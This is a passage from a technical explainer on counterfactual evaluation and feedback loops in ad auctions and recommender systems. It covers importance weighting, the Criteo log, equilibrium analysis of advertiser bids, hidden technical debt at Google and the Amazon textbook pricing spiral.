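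Bottou and colleagues had warned against dividing by the average weight when the log leaves some options unexplored. In the four-action example, if the log contained nothing on action 4, the weighted click rate would be 4.8 per cent and the average weight 0.5, so the self-normalised estimate would be 9.5 per cent, compared with a true rate of 7.3 per cent. Dividing this way amounts to assuming that the unexplored half of the new system's choices would do as well as the explored half.

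### A public test on 103 million ads

In 2016, Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues released a log from the advertising company Criteo with their paper *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods*. The log covers 103 million banner ads, each with one to six products. Criteo's system chose the products partly at random and recorded the probability of each choice. Before this release, researchers outside large companies had few real logs that included such probabilities.

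Lefortier and colleagues first checked whether the weights averaged 1, as they should for any new policy. For a policy that picks products uniformly at random, the average was 0.98 on banners with one product, 0.86 with three and 0.51 with six. The probabilities of whole banners were so small that many of the rare cases with huge weights never appeared in the log. The smallest recorded probability was about one in 500,000 for a single product and one in two quadrillion for six. The calculated confidence intervals were also unreliable, since the one around 0.51 was far too narrow to include 1.

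They therefore compared learning methods only on banners with one product.

| Method | Estimated clicks per 10,000 banners | 99% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 44.7 | ± 2.1 |
| Supervised click prediction | 48.4 | ± 3.3 |
| Criteo's logging system | 53.5 | ± 0.2 |
| Importance weighting | 54.1 | ± 2.5 |
| Doubly robust learning | 57.4 | ± 14.0 |
| POEM | 58.0 | ± 3.4 |

Supervised learning on the click log produced a policy worse than the system that had created the log. This is stronger evidence against the usual practice than a theoretical argument, although Lefortier and colleagues used only simple linear models and did little tuning. POEM's policy was about 8 per cent better than Criteo's system by an importance-weighted estimate, since nobody ran the policy on live traffic.

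### Estimates from logs in 2025 and 2026

*A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (Konishi, Ushiku and Saito, 2026) reports that companies usually use estimates from logs to decide which systems to test live, and A/B tests to decide which to launch. The South Korean internet company NAVER works this way. *Breaking Determinism* (Yeom, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company's engineers screen new click models for an ad auction they do not randomise.

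A deterministic auction shows the winning ad with probability 1 and every other ad with probability 0. Standard weighting gives a logged ad full weight if the new model would also choose it and no weight otherwise. If the new model would choose a different ad, the page counts as having no click, so no new model can appear better than the old one.

Yeom and colleagues address this by treating the competition as random. They estimate how the best competing score varies between auctions, then use this to calculate the probability that an ad with a given score would narrowly win, which replaces the missing probability. In a simulation, plain weighting with these probabilities had an average error of 356 percentage points in the predicted change in click rate. Self-normalising reduced the error to 20 points, and capping the largest 1 per cent of weights reduced it to 5.

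Yeom and colleagues then compared the method with a two-week A/B test of two click models. It correctly predicted the direction of the difference 92.9 per cent of the time, compared with 78.6 per cent for a simpler version. These percentages correspond to 13 and 11 days out of 14, so the advantage comes from two days of one test. The method also brings back the problem of hidden causes, because competing scores vary with queries and users and, as Yeom and colleagues acknowledge, it does not account for those differences.

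NAVER now uses the method routinely, and in one case its engineers did not test a new model because its estimate was low. This saves money if the estimate is right, but nobody will find out if it is wrong, because a model that fails the screening never gets live data.

Other recent results are more favourable. *Learning to Allocate Incentives for Incentivized Advertising via Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares estimates from logs with A/B tests for four deployment decisions. The two broadly agree on direction, although the estimates come from predictive models, not importance weighting. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) uses logs of past A/B tests to decide whether a company should switch to a policy that adapts as it learns. In its simulations, adapting helped when users differed in relevant ways but brought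 little benefit otherwise.

Importance weighting has also been used to improve A/B tests. In a simulation by Konishi and colleagues with two fairly similar algorithms, an ordinary A/B comparison ranked the worse one higher 27 per cent of the time. Comparing weighted estimates from one algorithm's log did so only 9 per cent of the time, even though each estimate was less precise by itself. Both estimates came from the same log, so a lucky sample raised both, and its effect largely cancelled out in the comparison. When the algorithms differed more, the weights became large and the advantage could disappear.

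Konishi and colleagues therefore applied weights to the data from both sides of an A/B test. Jeunen (2026), in *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation*, independently proposed a version that also works when the two groups differ in size. Each result gets the weight

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a|x) - \pi_{\text{old}}(a|x)}{\pi_{\text{log}}(a|x)}$$

where the numerator is the difference between the two systems' probabilities of choosing action $a$, and the denominator is the overall probability of that action in the test. Bottou and colleagues had used a weight of the same form in 2013 to compare two counterfactual settings. If both systems would show the same ad to a user, the weight is zero, because that user's click provides no information about which system is better. An ordinary A/B test counts the click in full and so adds noise to the comparison. In the experiments of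 Konishi and colleagues, which used viewing data from a video app, the weighted comparison needed 100 to 200 samples to bring the error rate down to 5 per cent, while the ordinary one needed 350 to 400.

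## How advertisers react, and the limits of single-page analysis

When Bing's engineers cut the mainline reserves by 18 per cent on part of their traffic, the results matched their estimates. Neither the estimates nor the live test included the reactions of users and advertisers. Bing assigned each page view to a group at random, so the same person could see a page with lower reserves and, a minute later, one with the usual reserves. Advertisers' bids applied to both groups. Nobody experienced the lower reserves consistently enough to react to them, and any reaction would have affected both groups.

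Bottou and colleagues set up the test this way to learn how Bing would have performed with other reserves "without incurring user or advertiser reactions".

### The isolation assumption

Importance weighting relies on the isolation assumption, under which the outcome of one page view does not affect the others. In the causal graph of a page view, this means the user's intent and the stock of ads come from a fixed distribution, whatever Bing showed before. Bottou and colleagues took the name from thermodynamics, where an isolated system exchanges no matter or energy with its surroundings.

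The assumption is reasonable over a few minutes but not over a few months. A search engine serves thousands of pages a second, and each page slightly changes how satisfied one user and a few advertisers are. After a few weeks the changes add up to a measurable effect.

Engineers could in principle connect the pages in one large graph, with arrows from the ads a user saw today to that user's searches tomorrow, but a graph of everything Bing ever served would provide only one data point. Bottou and colleagues thought it fairly easy to model all the auctions in one user's half-hour session together, but practically impossible to do so for several weeks of auctions.

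Since revenue is a poor guide under this assumption, Bottou and colleagues recommended measuring other quantities as stand-ins for the slow loops. For users, they suggested having people judge how relevant the ads are. For advertisers, they suggested estimating the surplus, which is what the clicks are worth to them minus what they pay.

A search engine can work out a lower limit on what a click is worth to an advertiser from the advertiser's choice of bid, as Varian (2009) showed in *Online Ad Auctions*. Suppose an advertiser pays $100 for 100 clicks, and half its bid would have brought 70 clicks for $40. Since it chose the higher bid, the extra 30 clicks must be worth at least the extra $60. That makes each click worth at least $2, and all 100 clicks at least $200. Varian simulated halving the bids in a proprietary sample of auctions and estimated that clicks were worth 2 to 2.3 times what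 advertisers spent on them.

Varian predicted how many clicks an ad would get in a lower position by using one average position effect for all ads. The same simplification kept the worse ad on top in Bottou's example, and an error in the click curve would also distort Varian's estimate of the surplus.

Stand-ins can indicate that a change may do harm later, but not how much revenue it will lose. Google's engineers measured part of the user loop directly. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes studies of "ads blindness and sightedness", meaning changes in how readily people interact with ads on Google's results pages. According to a blog post about this research, *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), showing fewer ads earned Google less at first but more in the long run, so Google halved the advertising it showed on mobile devices.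 A test that ended before users had adapted would have favoured more ads.

### Letting the bids settle

For the advertiser loop, Bottou and colleagues proposed a method from physics called quasi-static analysis. They imagined the search engine changing a setting $\theta$ so slowly that advertisers always had time to adjust their bids. They then asked how the engine would have performed if $\theta$ had been slightly different and the bids had settled before data collection began.

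In their model, a click is worth $V_a$ to advertiser $a$. The advertiser expects $Y_a$ clicks at a total cost of $Z_a$, both of which depend on $\theta$ and on everyone's bids. It chooses its own bid $b_a$ to maximise

$$U_a = V_a Y_a - Z_a$$

At the best bid, a tiny increase in the bid adds as much to the cost as to the value of the clicks:

$$\frac{\partial Z_a}{\partial b_a} = V_a\,\frac{\partial Y_a}{\partial b_a} \qquad\text{so}\qquad V_a = \frac{\partial Z_a/\partial b_a}{\partial Y_a/\partial b_a}$$

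A click is therefore worth what one more click would cost. If bidding ten cents more brings 10 extra clicks and adds $40 to the bill, a click must be worth $4 to the advertiser. Otherwise it would already have changed its bid. (The July 2013 text of the paper prints this ratio upside down, which would give clicks per dollar.)

To use the formula, the engine has to find out how clicks and costs respond to the bid. It can't randomise bids, because advertisers expect to pay prices based on the bids they entered. But an ad's score is its bid times its click estimate, so multiplying either one by 1.25 puts the same ads on the page.

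In the earlier auction example, ad B has a bid of $4.00 and a click estimate of 0.05, so its score is 0.20, just below A's 0.24. A multiplier of 1.25 raises B's score to 0.25, which moves it above A. If the multiplier is applied to the bid, B's price is 0.24 divided by 0.05, or $4.80 per click, which is more than its bid. If it is applied to the click estimate, the price is 0.24 divided by 0.0625, or $3.84. The engine can charge $3.84 and use $4.80 in its analysis.

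With log-normal multipliers like those Bing used for the reserves, the slope for clicks has a simple estimate:

$$\frac{\partial Y_a}{\partial \ln b_a} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)\,\frac{\varepsilon_i}{\sigma}$$

Here $y_i$ is the number of clicks the ad received on page $i$, $\bar y$ is its average, $\varepsilon_i$ is the random number behind the multiplier and $\sigma$ is the spread. If the ad gets more clicks on pages where its multiplier was high, the slope is positive. The slope for costs is calculated the same way. These estimates avoid the huge weights that can make importance weighting unreliable, because they cover only tiny changes to the system that produced the log.

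The last step is to work out how the bids move. When $\theta$ changes, the condition for the best bid must still hold for every advertiser at its new bid. This gives one linear equation per advertiser, and solving them together gives each bid's response, $db_a = \Xi_a\,d\theta$. The effect on any quantity $Y$, such as total clicks or revenue, is then

$$\frac{dY}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial Y}{\partial\theta} + \sum_a \frac{\partial Y}{\partial b_a}\,\Xi_a$$

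The first term is the direct effect with all bids fixed, which a single-page estimate measures. The sum adds the effect of the advertisers' reactions.

### A price rise that loses money

The two parts can have opposite signs. Suppose one advertiser values a click at $4 and gets 100 clicks a day for every dollar of its bid. On average, it pays a fraction $\theta$ of its bid for each click. If it bids $b$ dollars, its daily surplus is $400b - 100\theta b^2$, so its best bid is $2/\theta$. Currently $\theta$ is 0.50, and the search engine is considering raising it to 0.55.

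| | $\theta$ = 0.50 | $\theta$ = 0.55, same bid | $\theta$ = 0.55, best new bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bid | $4.00 | $4.00 | $3.64 |
| Clicks per day | 400 | 400 | 364 |
| Average price per click | $2.00 | $2.20 | $2.00 |
| Revenue per day | $800 | $880 | $727 |
| Advertiser's surplus per day | $800 | $720 | $727 |

The engine earns $80 more a day if the bid stays the same, but $73 less than at the start once the advertiser has adjusted.

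The formula gives the same result for small changes. Raising $\theta$ by 0.01 adds $16 a day at the old bid. But the advertiser then lowers its bid by 8 cents, and each cent costs the engine $4 a day, or $32 in total. The engine therefore loses a net $16 a day.

The surplus would have been a warning here, since it falls from $800 to $720 before the advertiser does anything. The table also shows why the advertiser might react slowly. Lowering the bid earns the advertiser only about $7 a day but costs the engine $153. Advertisers whose bids are near the best bid lose little by leaving them alone, so an engine could keep the extra revenue for quite a while before losing it.

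### Advertisers the equations leave out

Bottou and colleagues acknowledged that the method cannot estimate what a click is worth to an advertiser that bids too little for its ads to appear, because there are no data for it. The calculation therefore leaves out advertisers who might start competing if conditions improved. Many other ads appear too rarely for accurate estimates, although pooling similar advertisers helps somewhat.

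Some advertisers bid far more than they expect to pay because they trust the second-price rule to keep the price reasonable. Changing such a bid slightly affects neither their clicks nor their costs, so the formula for $V_a$ becomes zero divided by zero. The engine could cap bids low enough to affect these advertisers, but this would give only a lower limit on $V_a$.

The equations can also become singular, meaning they no longer determine a unique response. Bottou and colleagues expected this when, for instance, advertisers can't find a bid that gives them a satisfactory return. What such advertisers do next depends on things outside the model.

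Estimating the bid responses takes a lot of data too, because they depend on second derivatives, which describe how the slopes change. With $\sigma$ at 0.3, estimating a second derivative with respect to an advertiser's own bid takes roughly 20 times as many pages as estimating a first derivative to the same absolute error. The equations also require a second derivative for each pair of competing advertisers.

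Bottou and colleagues reported no experiment with the method. They suggested extending it to users, which would require separate experiments on how people respond to better or worse ads. They wrote that the programme had "not yet been fully realized".

### Small changes and runaway loops

Quasi-static analysis can describe a feedback loop that amplifies a change, as long as the loop is stable. Suppose two rivals each raise their bid by 90 cents for every dollar the other adds. If a new scoring rule first leads each of them to add one cent, both bids end up ten cents higher. The linear equations give this answer correctly, with the same amplification factor $1/(1-g)$ as for accumulating errors and a gain $g$ of 0.9.

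The predicted response grows without limit as the gain approaches 1, and at exactly 1 the equations are singular. Nearly singular equations may therefore be a sign that the system is close to a runaway loop.

When the gain is above 1, the equations have a solution again, but it is wrong. With a gain of 1.5, the formula gives $1/(1-1.5)$, or −2, so it predicts that both bids fall by two cents. They would actually rise until something else stopped them. The equations give the new equilibrium, which is a correct prediction only if the bids move to it. Engineers would have to check separately that bids return to equilibrium after a small disturbance.

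Small changes also reveal little about a loop that has already locked in a bad result. In Bottou's context C1, the worse ad stays on top after any slight change in the scores, so the slopes show no gain, even though swapping the two ads would bring 12 more clicks per 1,000 pages.

An engineer could make a large change in small steps, measuring the slopes again after each one. This works if the equilibrium moves smoothly. It can fail if many users leave at once when the ads get bad enough, because the slopes measured beforehand may not predict this.

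*Experimenting in Equilibrium* (Wager and Xu, 2019) presents a method for estimating the effect of market-wide changes from small individual ones, in markets such as ride-sharing. An ordinary A/B test that pays a few drivers more will overestimate how many extra drivers a general pay rise would attract, because a general rise leaves more drivers sharing the same passengers. Wager and Xu instead vary each driver's pay by a tiny random amount, measure the response, and use a model of how passengers are shared out to calculate the effect of a general rise. In their simulation, repeated small steps took the payment from 30 to about 17, close to the best value.

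The method relies on drivers affecting one another only through a few totals, such as the number of active drivers. Search advertisers compete with particular rivals for particular keywords, so it would be hard to find equally simple totals for an ad auction.

Experiments on separate parts of a market can measure larger changes. Wager and Xu describe earlier work that changed the auction rules for whole groups of keywords, on the grounds that the rules for one keyword barely affect bids on others. Advertisers can then react fully within each group. The disadvantage is a small sample. A company with 200 million customers in 100 countries has only 100 independent units if it randomises by country.

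### Advertisers who are still learning

The equilibrium method assumes that active advertisers have found their best bids. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, examined a week of Bing data from nine advertising accounts in one industry. They chose accounts that changed their bids often, up to several times an hour, and so probably used bidding software.

Without assuming equilibrium, they looked for the value per click that made the advertiser's bidding on each listing (an ad and its keyword) look as sensible as possible. They then compared what the advertiser gained over the week with what the best single bid would have gained.

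For about 30 per cent of an account's listings, the shortfall was practically zero, as the equilibrium condition requires. For the rest, the shortfall was spread fairly evenly between zero and 40 per cent. Nekipelov and colleagues concluded that many of these advertisers were still learning how to bid. Since these were among Bing's most active bidders, the equilibrium assumption probably fits occasional bidders even less well.

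*Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning* (Noti and Syrgkanis, 2020) tested the two views by predicting bids in Bing data. Models that assume advertisers learn from experience did better than models that assume they always choose the best response to their competitors. The learning models also did significantly better than standard machine learning when conditions changed between the training and test periods. This is encouraging for predicting reactions to a new auction rule, which is also a change in conditions.

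### Budgets that run out

Page views can affect one another within a single day, even if nobody changes a bid. Most campaigns have a budget, and once it is spent, their ads stop appearing.

Suppose a keyword brings 1,000 clicks a day, spread evenly over the day. Advertiser A pays $1.00 per click and has a budget of $500, so its money runs out at midday. Advertiser B takes over and pays $0.40 per click. The search engine earns $500 from A and $200 from B, or $700 in total.

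Now a new click model lowers A's click estimate by a fifth, which raises its price to $1.25. A single-page estimate keeps the eligible ads on each logged page fixed, so it includes A all morning and gives a predicted revenue of $825. But A's budget runs out after 400 clicks, B gets the other 600, and the engine earns $740. If B's budget is only $200, revenue stays at $700 and the last 100 clicks go unsold.

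*Counterfactual simulations for large scale systems with burnout variables* (Heymann, 2025) develops a way to include these effects. Replaying millions of auctions in order while tracking every budget takes too long. The method first estimates when each campaign will run out of money. Computers can then process the auctions in parallel, because these estimates determine which campaigns are active in each one.

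In a simulation with 100 campaigns and a million auctions, the method's results closely matched a full replay, while running a small random sample of auctions and scaling up could be far off. In a test based on Yahoo bidding data, where the number of auctions rose from 100,000 to 150,000 a day and budgets stayed fixed, the method predicted each campaign's spending better than scaling up the previous day's figures.

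Budgets do not always reverse a conclusion. *Auctions Meet Bandits* (2025) describes simulations of how an ad platform's revenue depends on its initial estimates for new ads. Daily spending limits lowered revenue, but higher initial estimates still produced more revenue than lower ones.

Heymann's simulation still leaves out slower reactions, such as an advertiser valuing a user less after showing them many banners. It also keeps the existing click models, trained on data collected under the old auction rules, and assumes the resulting bias is negligible. Shared training data can also spoil a live A/B test, because clicks gathered under one model may help train the other. *BAFF* (2026) tests ways to filter such data in a simulated ad auction, using a model trained without interference as the reference.

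## Feedback loops as technical debt at Google

Engineers at Google treated this kind of interference between systems as a maintenance cost. In the workshop paper *Machine Learning: The High Interest Credit Card of Technical Debt*, Sculley, Davydov and colleagues (2014) listed feedback loops among the reasons learning systems become expensive to maintain. A year later, they and several co-authors published a revised version, *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, at the main conference, now called NeurIPS. Several of them had also worked on the 2013 paper about Google's ad click model. Neither of the technical debt papers contains experiments or new algorithms. Sculley and colleagues wrote that they wanted to make other engineers more aware of the long-term trade-offs.

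### Technical debt in learning systems

The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the metaphor of technical debt in 1992 to describe the extra work that building software quickly creates later. Like financial debt, it can be worth taking on. Engineers usually reduce it by tidying the code, adding tests and deleting unused parts.

Sculley and colleagues argued that the usual ways of reducing technical debt are not enough for a learning system, because much of its debt comes from the way data connect one system to another. They estimated that machine learning code may make up 5 per cent or less of a mature system, with most of the rest moving data in and out of it.

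Programmers normally divide software into parts with strict boundaries so they can change one part without breaking the others. For machine learning, Sculley and colleagues proposed the rule "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If an engineer adds an input to a click model, training may shift the weights of all the other inputs. The rule also applies to training settings and data selection.

Improving one model can make a system's combined predictions worse. Suppose a site averages the predictions of two click models whose errors are independent and have a variance of 1 each. The average then has an error variance of 0.5. An engineer cuts one model's error variance to 0.8, but its errors now have a correlation of 0.5 with the other model's. The error variance of the average rises to 0.67.

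Engineers may build a small model to correct another model's output for a slightly different purpose, and then a third to correct the second. Sculley and colleagues warned that such a chain can reach a deadlock, in which improving any one model makes the whole system worse.

### Undeclared consumers

These problems are harder to manage if the engineers don't know which systems depend on their model. An undeclared consumer is a system that uses a model's predictions without the model's maintainers knowing. For example, a model may write its predictions to a log, and an engineer on another team with a deadline may build a system that reads it.

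Suppose a click model's estimates are 20 per cent too high, and a second system has learned to scale them down to the correct level. If the first team fixes the error without telling anyone, the second system's figures will be 17 per cent too low until somebody retrains it. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a marketing team that quietly reuses a model built to judge the mood of customer-support messages. When the model's makers change how the model splits up text, the marketing team's reports go wrong.

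In both cases the influence runs in one direction only. A loop arises if the second system's actions also change what the first one learns from. In an example that Sculley and colleagues gave in 2014, a model predicts clicks on news headlines, and another component starts using the predictions to choose the size of the type. As with the ads in ever larger type, clicks and type size could keep raising each other, here through the model's training. (Bottou also used fonts in an example a year later.)

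The click model's team would see its predictions rise and then come true. The model would pass one of the checks that Sculley and colleagues recommended in 2015, which compares the average prediction with the average outcome. The cause would be in another team's code, which the first team has no reason to read.

They therefore recommended access restrictions, or strict agreements about who may use a model's output. Access restrictions help the team find every system that reads the predictions directly, but not systems that affect the same users without reading them. For systems that depend on a changing signal, they also described using a frozen copy of it as a safeguard. If the type-size component used last year's version of the click model, its own effect on clicks could not raise that version's weights, though the frozen model would gradually become out of date.

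### A click count that takes weeks to settle

Another of the 2014 examples involves only one model, which predicts clicks on news headlines. One of its inputs is the number of headlines the user clicked in the past week. If an engineer improves the model, users get better headlines and click more, but the weekly count takes a week to fully reflect the increase. The model's predictions then change again because the count has changed.

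Sculley and colleagues gave no numbers for this. Suppose the site shows more headlines to people who seem more interested. Based on the model's estimates, it shows each user 50 headlines a week, plus 5 for every click the week before. If users click 10 per cent of the headlines they see, a typical user settles at 100 headlines and 10 clicks a week. A better model then raises the click rate to 11 per cent.

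| Week | Clicks in the week before | Headlines shown | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 10.00 | 100.0 | 10.00 |
| 1 | 10.00 | 100.0 | 11.00 |
| 2 | 11.00 | 105.0 | 11.55 |
| 3 | 11.55 | 107.8 | 11.85 |
| 4 | 11.85 | 109.3 | 12.02 |
| Eventually | 12.22 | 111.1 | 12.22 |

Each extra click brings 5 more headlines the following week, and the user clicks 11 per cent of them, so the gain of this loop is 0.55. A one-week test would find 10 per cent more clicks, but the eventual increase is 22 per cent. About nine-tenths of that increase appears within four weeks. A team that tests one change at a time and waits four weeks for each can test 13 changes a year, instead of 52 with one-week tests.

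A longer test helps only if each user stays with one version of the model. If the site assigns page views at random, as Bing did when it tested lower reserves, the same weekly count affects both versions. The new version then gets 10 per cent more clicks than the old one however long the test lasts, and the comparison never shows the rest of the increase.

Retraining can prolong the adjustment. In week 1, a user with a count of 10 clicks 11 times, so a model trained on that week predicts 10 per cent more future clicks per past click than before. If the site therefore shows 5.5 headlines per past click instead of 5, clicks rise towards 13.9 a week instead of 12.2. But once clicks settle, each week resembles the one before, and later training lowers the weight on the count again. Sculley and colleagues pointed out that the whole adjustment could take much longer than a week.

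They advised engineers to look for hidden loops and remove them where feasible. In this example, the site could replace the count of past clicks with the user's click rate. Showing more headlines raises the count but not the rate, so clicks would stop rising in week 2, at 11.55, and the model could still identify the users who are keen on news.

### Direct and hidden loops

In 2015, Sculley and colleagues divided feedback loops into direct ones, in which a model affects the selection of its own training data, and hidden ones, in which two systems affect each other. They dropped the example from their 2014 paper, a feature that counted the news headlines a user had clicked in the past week.

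The weekly count fits neither definition well, because it involves a single model and the loop changes an input's value, not the selection of training examples. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026), a review of 84 works, uses the more exact name "feature feedback loop", taken from the 2023 classification of feedback loops.

In their 2015 paper, Sculley and colleagues restated the concern about delay more generally, writing that any feedback loop is harder to detect if it acts gradually, for instance because engineers update the model infrequently. They called the resulting difficulty of predicting a model's behaviour before release "analysis debt". The headline team in the example takes on this debt by adding one convenient input, and then has to run longer tests for every later change.

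"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" cautioned that bandit algorithms might not scale, so it suggested other ways to reduce the problem of direct feedback loops. Engineers could add some randomisation, for which the paper cited the work of Bottou and colleagues on Bing, or isolate certain parts of the data from the model's influence.

For example, a site could isolate some of its data by letting a fixed rule choose the ads on 1 per cent of its pages and using those pages to evaluate new models. The model under test then does not choose the ads that produce the test data. But if the fixed rule never shows ad D from the earlier auction, the isolated pages contain no data about D, while random choices would eventually provide some. The isolation is also incomplete if the same people visit the other 99 per cent of pages, because what they see there can change how they behave on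 the isolated ones.

The headline example is a reinforcement learning problem because the weekly count is part of the context and depends on which headlines the site has shown. A contextual bandit would therefore not be the correct solution, even in theory.

Sculley and colleagues considered hidden loops more difficult than direct ones, which are at least a statistical problem that machine learning researchers may find natural to study. Apart from controls on undeclared consumers, they offered no specific remedy for hidden loops. In their example of a page with products and reviews, the two teams work for the same company and can share information. In their other example, two investment companies each use a model to predict the stock market. If one company improves its model or introduces a bug, its trades change, which may affect what the other company buys and sells.

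The two companies might not expect trouble, because neither one's trading would cause a runaway rise on its own. Suppose each company's trading adds 0.6 percentage points to a share's price for every point the price has just risen. If only one of them trades this way, a chance rise of 1 per cent eventually grows to 2.5 per cent and stops there. If both do, together they add 1.2 points for every point, so each rise is larger than the last until one of them stops buying. Testing a model on old prices would not reveal this, because old prices do not respond to new trades.

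The examples in both papers illustrate feedback loops but include no measurements. Sculley and colleagues did not report how often the loops occurred at Google or how much they cost. They did give a figure for another kind of debt, citing the trading firm Knight Capital's loss of $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly. Their concern about loops deserves some weight because they had worked on large live systems, but it doesn't establish whether the loops were common or rare.

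### The $23 million book

One loop between separate firms is well documented because anyone could watch it on Amazon. In 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's laboratory at Berkeley tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook on developmental biology. Eisen recounted in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011) that used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of two new copies cost $1,730,045.91.

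Eisen followed the prices and worked out the sellers' rules. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its competitor, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than anyone else. Eisen suspected that bordeebook had no copy and planned to buy one elsewhere if a customer ordered it, so it needed to charge more than its competitor.

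Each rule is harmless if the other seller's price stays put. Together, they multiplied both prices each day by

$$g = 0.9983 \times 1.270589 \approx 1.268$$

At this rate, a price doubles about every three days. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* gives bordeebook's first observed price as $2,198,177.95. Ten rounds of growth would raise that almost exactly to the peak of $23,698,655.93, reached on 18 April. The next day, profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. If the spiral had started from about $134.97, it would have taken 51 rounds, or just over seven weeks, to reach the peak.

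The gain would have been below 1 if bordeebook had added less than 0.17 per cent to profnath's price, or if profnath had undercut bordeebook by more than 21 per cent. A maximum price would also have stopped the spiral, but Eisen noted that the sellers' software had no such check. Sculley and colleagues later recommended similar limits for systems that take actions such as bidding, and recommended alerting a person whenever a system reaches its limit.

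Both rules were fixed formulas rather than learned from data, so the case is an example of a feedback loop through a market, but not of machine learning. The loop did not need customers, because each program responded only to the other's listed price. A program that learned from sales would have received some evidence of a problem, since presumably nobody paid two million dollars for the book.

A loop between learning systems would be harder to find in another respect. Eisen could work out the pricing rules because the prices were public and the two factors stayed the same. Investment firms usually keep their models secret, and retraining can change how the models respond to each other.

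### How common are such loops?

Later case reports and literature reviews do not show what share of deployed systems have harmful feedback loops. In *Software Engineering Challenges of Deep Learning*, Arpteg, Brinne and colleagues (2018) examined seven company projects and recorded which of 12 problems each had clearly experienced. Two projects had unintended feedback loops. One was a neural network that Swedish banks had used for more than ten years to value property, and the other recommended media on a streaming service. All seven had problems with testing.

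Arpteg and colleagues warned that the predictions of a widely used property valuation system can become self-fulfilling. The banks' network learned partly from past sales. If banks lend up to the system's valuation and buyers offer as much as they can borrow, sale prices move towards the valuation and then enter the training data. Arpteg and colleagues did not publish measurements of the loop in either project. They chose the seven projects to illustrate different problems, and some had not gone beyond a prototype, so two out of seven is not a reliable estimate of how common loops are.

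Tukur and colleagues reviewed 60 studies of technical debt in AI systems. Nine of them discuss hidden feedback loops and six discuss undeclared consumers. The 2015 Google paper discusses both. By comparison, 27 of the studies discuss problems with data quality. These counts measure how often researchers mention a problem, which may have little to do with how often engineers encounter it.

The term "hidden feedback loop" has also become broader. Tukur and colleagues use it whenever a model's outputs unintentionally influence its future inputs. Their example, a recommender that keeps suggesting similar articles and so narrows its own training data, is a direct loop in Google's terms. The nine studies therefore can't be taken as a count of research on loops between systems.

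Fybish and Susnjak write, without giving a count, that feedback loops are common in product recommendation and medical diagnosis but less so in weather forecasting. The contrast is plausible, since a forecast can change people's behavior but not the weather.

More evidence is available about how researchers test remedies for direct loops. In *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025) looked for methods that reduce bias in systems that retrain on their own results. Only 24 of 347 papers met their requirement of a test with model updates. Of these, 14 used only simulations and 10 included tests on live users. Stoecker and colleagues also cite a survey in which 115 of 127 studies tested their methods on fixed data without updating the model.

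Researchers have found in simulations that a remedy that works at first may fail after many rounds of retraining, so a test on fixed data can be misleading. Seventeen of the 24 papers had at least one author from industry, so some companies evidently regard feedback loops as a practical problem. The search covered only a few sources and selected papers that proposed a remedy, so it can't show how many companies have the problem.

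*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a rare experimental measurement of how new data can change a live recommender. It studied a spring 2022 campaign on a large Chinese short-video platform, for which 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling people to go to sleep. The platform randomly assigned 10 per cent of its users to the campaign. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the recommender raised the reminders' scores for each of these users until one had appeared in the user's feed. In the sample analysed, about 18 per cent of the campaign group received a reminder, compared with 2 per cent of the control group.

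The reminders had the opposite of their intended effect. Late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent during the campaign week and overall use by 2.18 per cent, and use stayed higher for several weeks after the bonus ended. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the data the reminders gave the recommender. It had previously shown some users too few celebrity videos to detect that they liked them, much as ad D's low estimate kept the ad off the page. After the reminders, it showed these users more celebrity entertainment.

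On this account, the campaign disturbed a direct feedback loop, and the recommender began to match users' tastes better, which reduced their sleep. The case also illustrates analysis debt, because an evaluation that ended with the campaign would have missed the later weeks of extra use, and one that assumed a fixed recommender could not have predicted them.

Random assignment is convincing evidence that the campaign caused the increase, but the explanation is less certain. Some users may have formed a habit of watching late at night. Luo and colleagues partly address this with evidence that the mix of recommended videos changed after the campaign, but a change in users' habits could also have changed the recommendations. The effect is also surprisingly large. If the percentages are averages over everyone assigned to the campaign, the effect came from the roughly one in six users who received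 a reminder because of it. Those users' late-night use would then have nearly doubled after a single boosted video, generally less than 30 seconds long.

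## Two learning systems on one page

Random exploration is the usual remedy for a system that sees results only for its own choices. It can fail if a second learning system reacts to the random choices. In his 2015 keynote, Bottou gave an example in which two teams work on the same web page.

### The red team and the blue team

The red team owns the code that selects what to recommend. Its members know the bandit literature, so their code shows a small proportion of random recommendations. The blue team owns the code that selects fonts and colours for everything on the page, to emphasise what users will like. The blue team's own click model easily detects that some of the red team's recommendations are not very good, so the blue team's code prints those in a smaller font.

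When the red team analyses its exploration traffic, it finds little to improve, so it cuts exploration. Whenever it tries new features in its click model, a randomised test shows worse performance. The team is pleased because it seems to have got the model right the first time.

### A better item in smaller type

Bottou gave no click rates for this example, so the following ones are invented.

| | Normal type | Small type |
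|---|---|---|
| Current recommendation | 4% | 2% |
| New item | 5% | 2.5% |

Suppose the site has a million page views a day, with one recommendation on each. The red team's code shows the current favourite on 98 per cent of pages and picks at random from 100 candidates on the rest. The blue team's model has learned that items shown often get more clicks than items shown rarely. This is usually true because recommenders show good items more often, and Richardson and colleagues saw the same pattern in search ads. The blue team's code therefore prints the favourite in normal type and the random items in small type.

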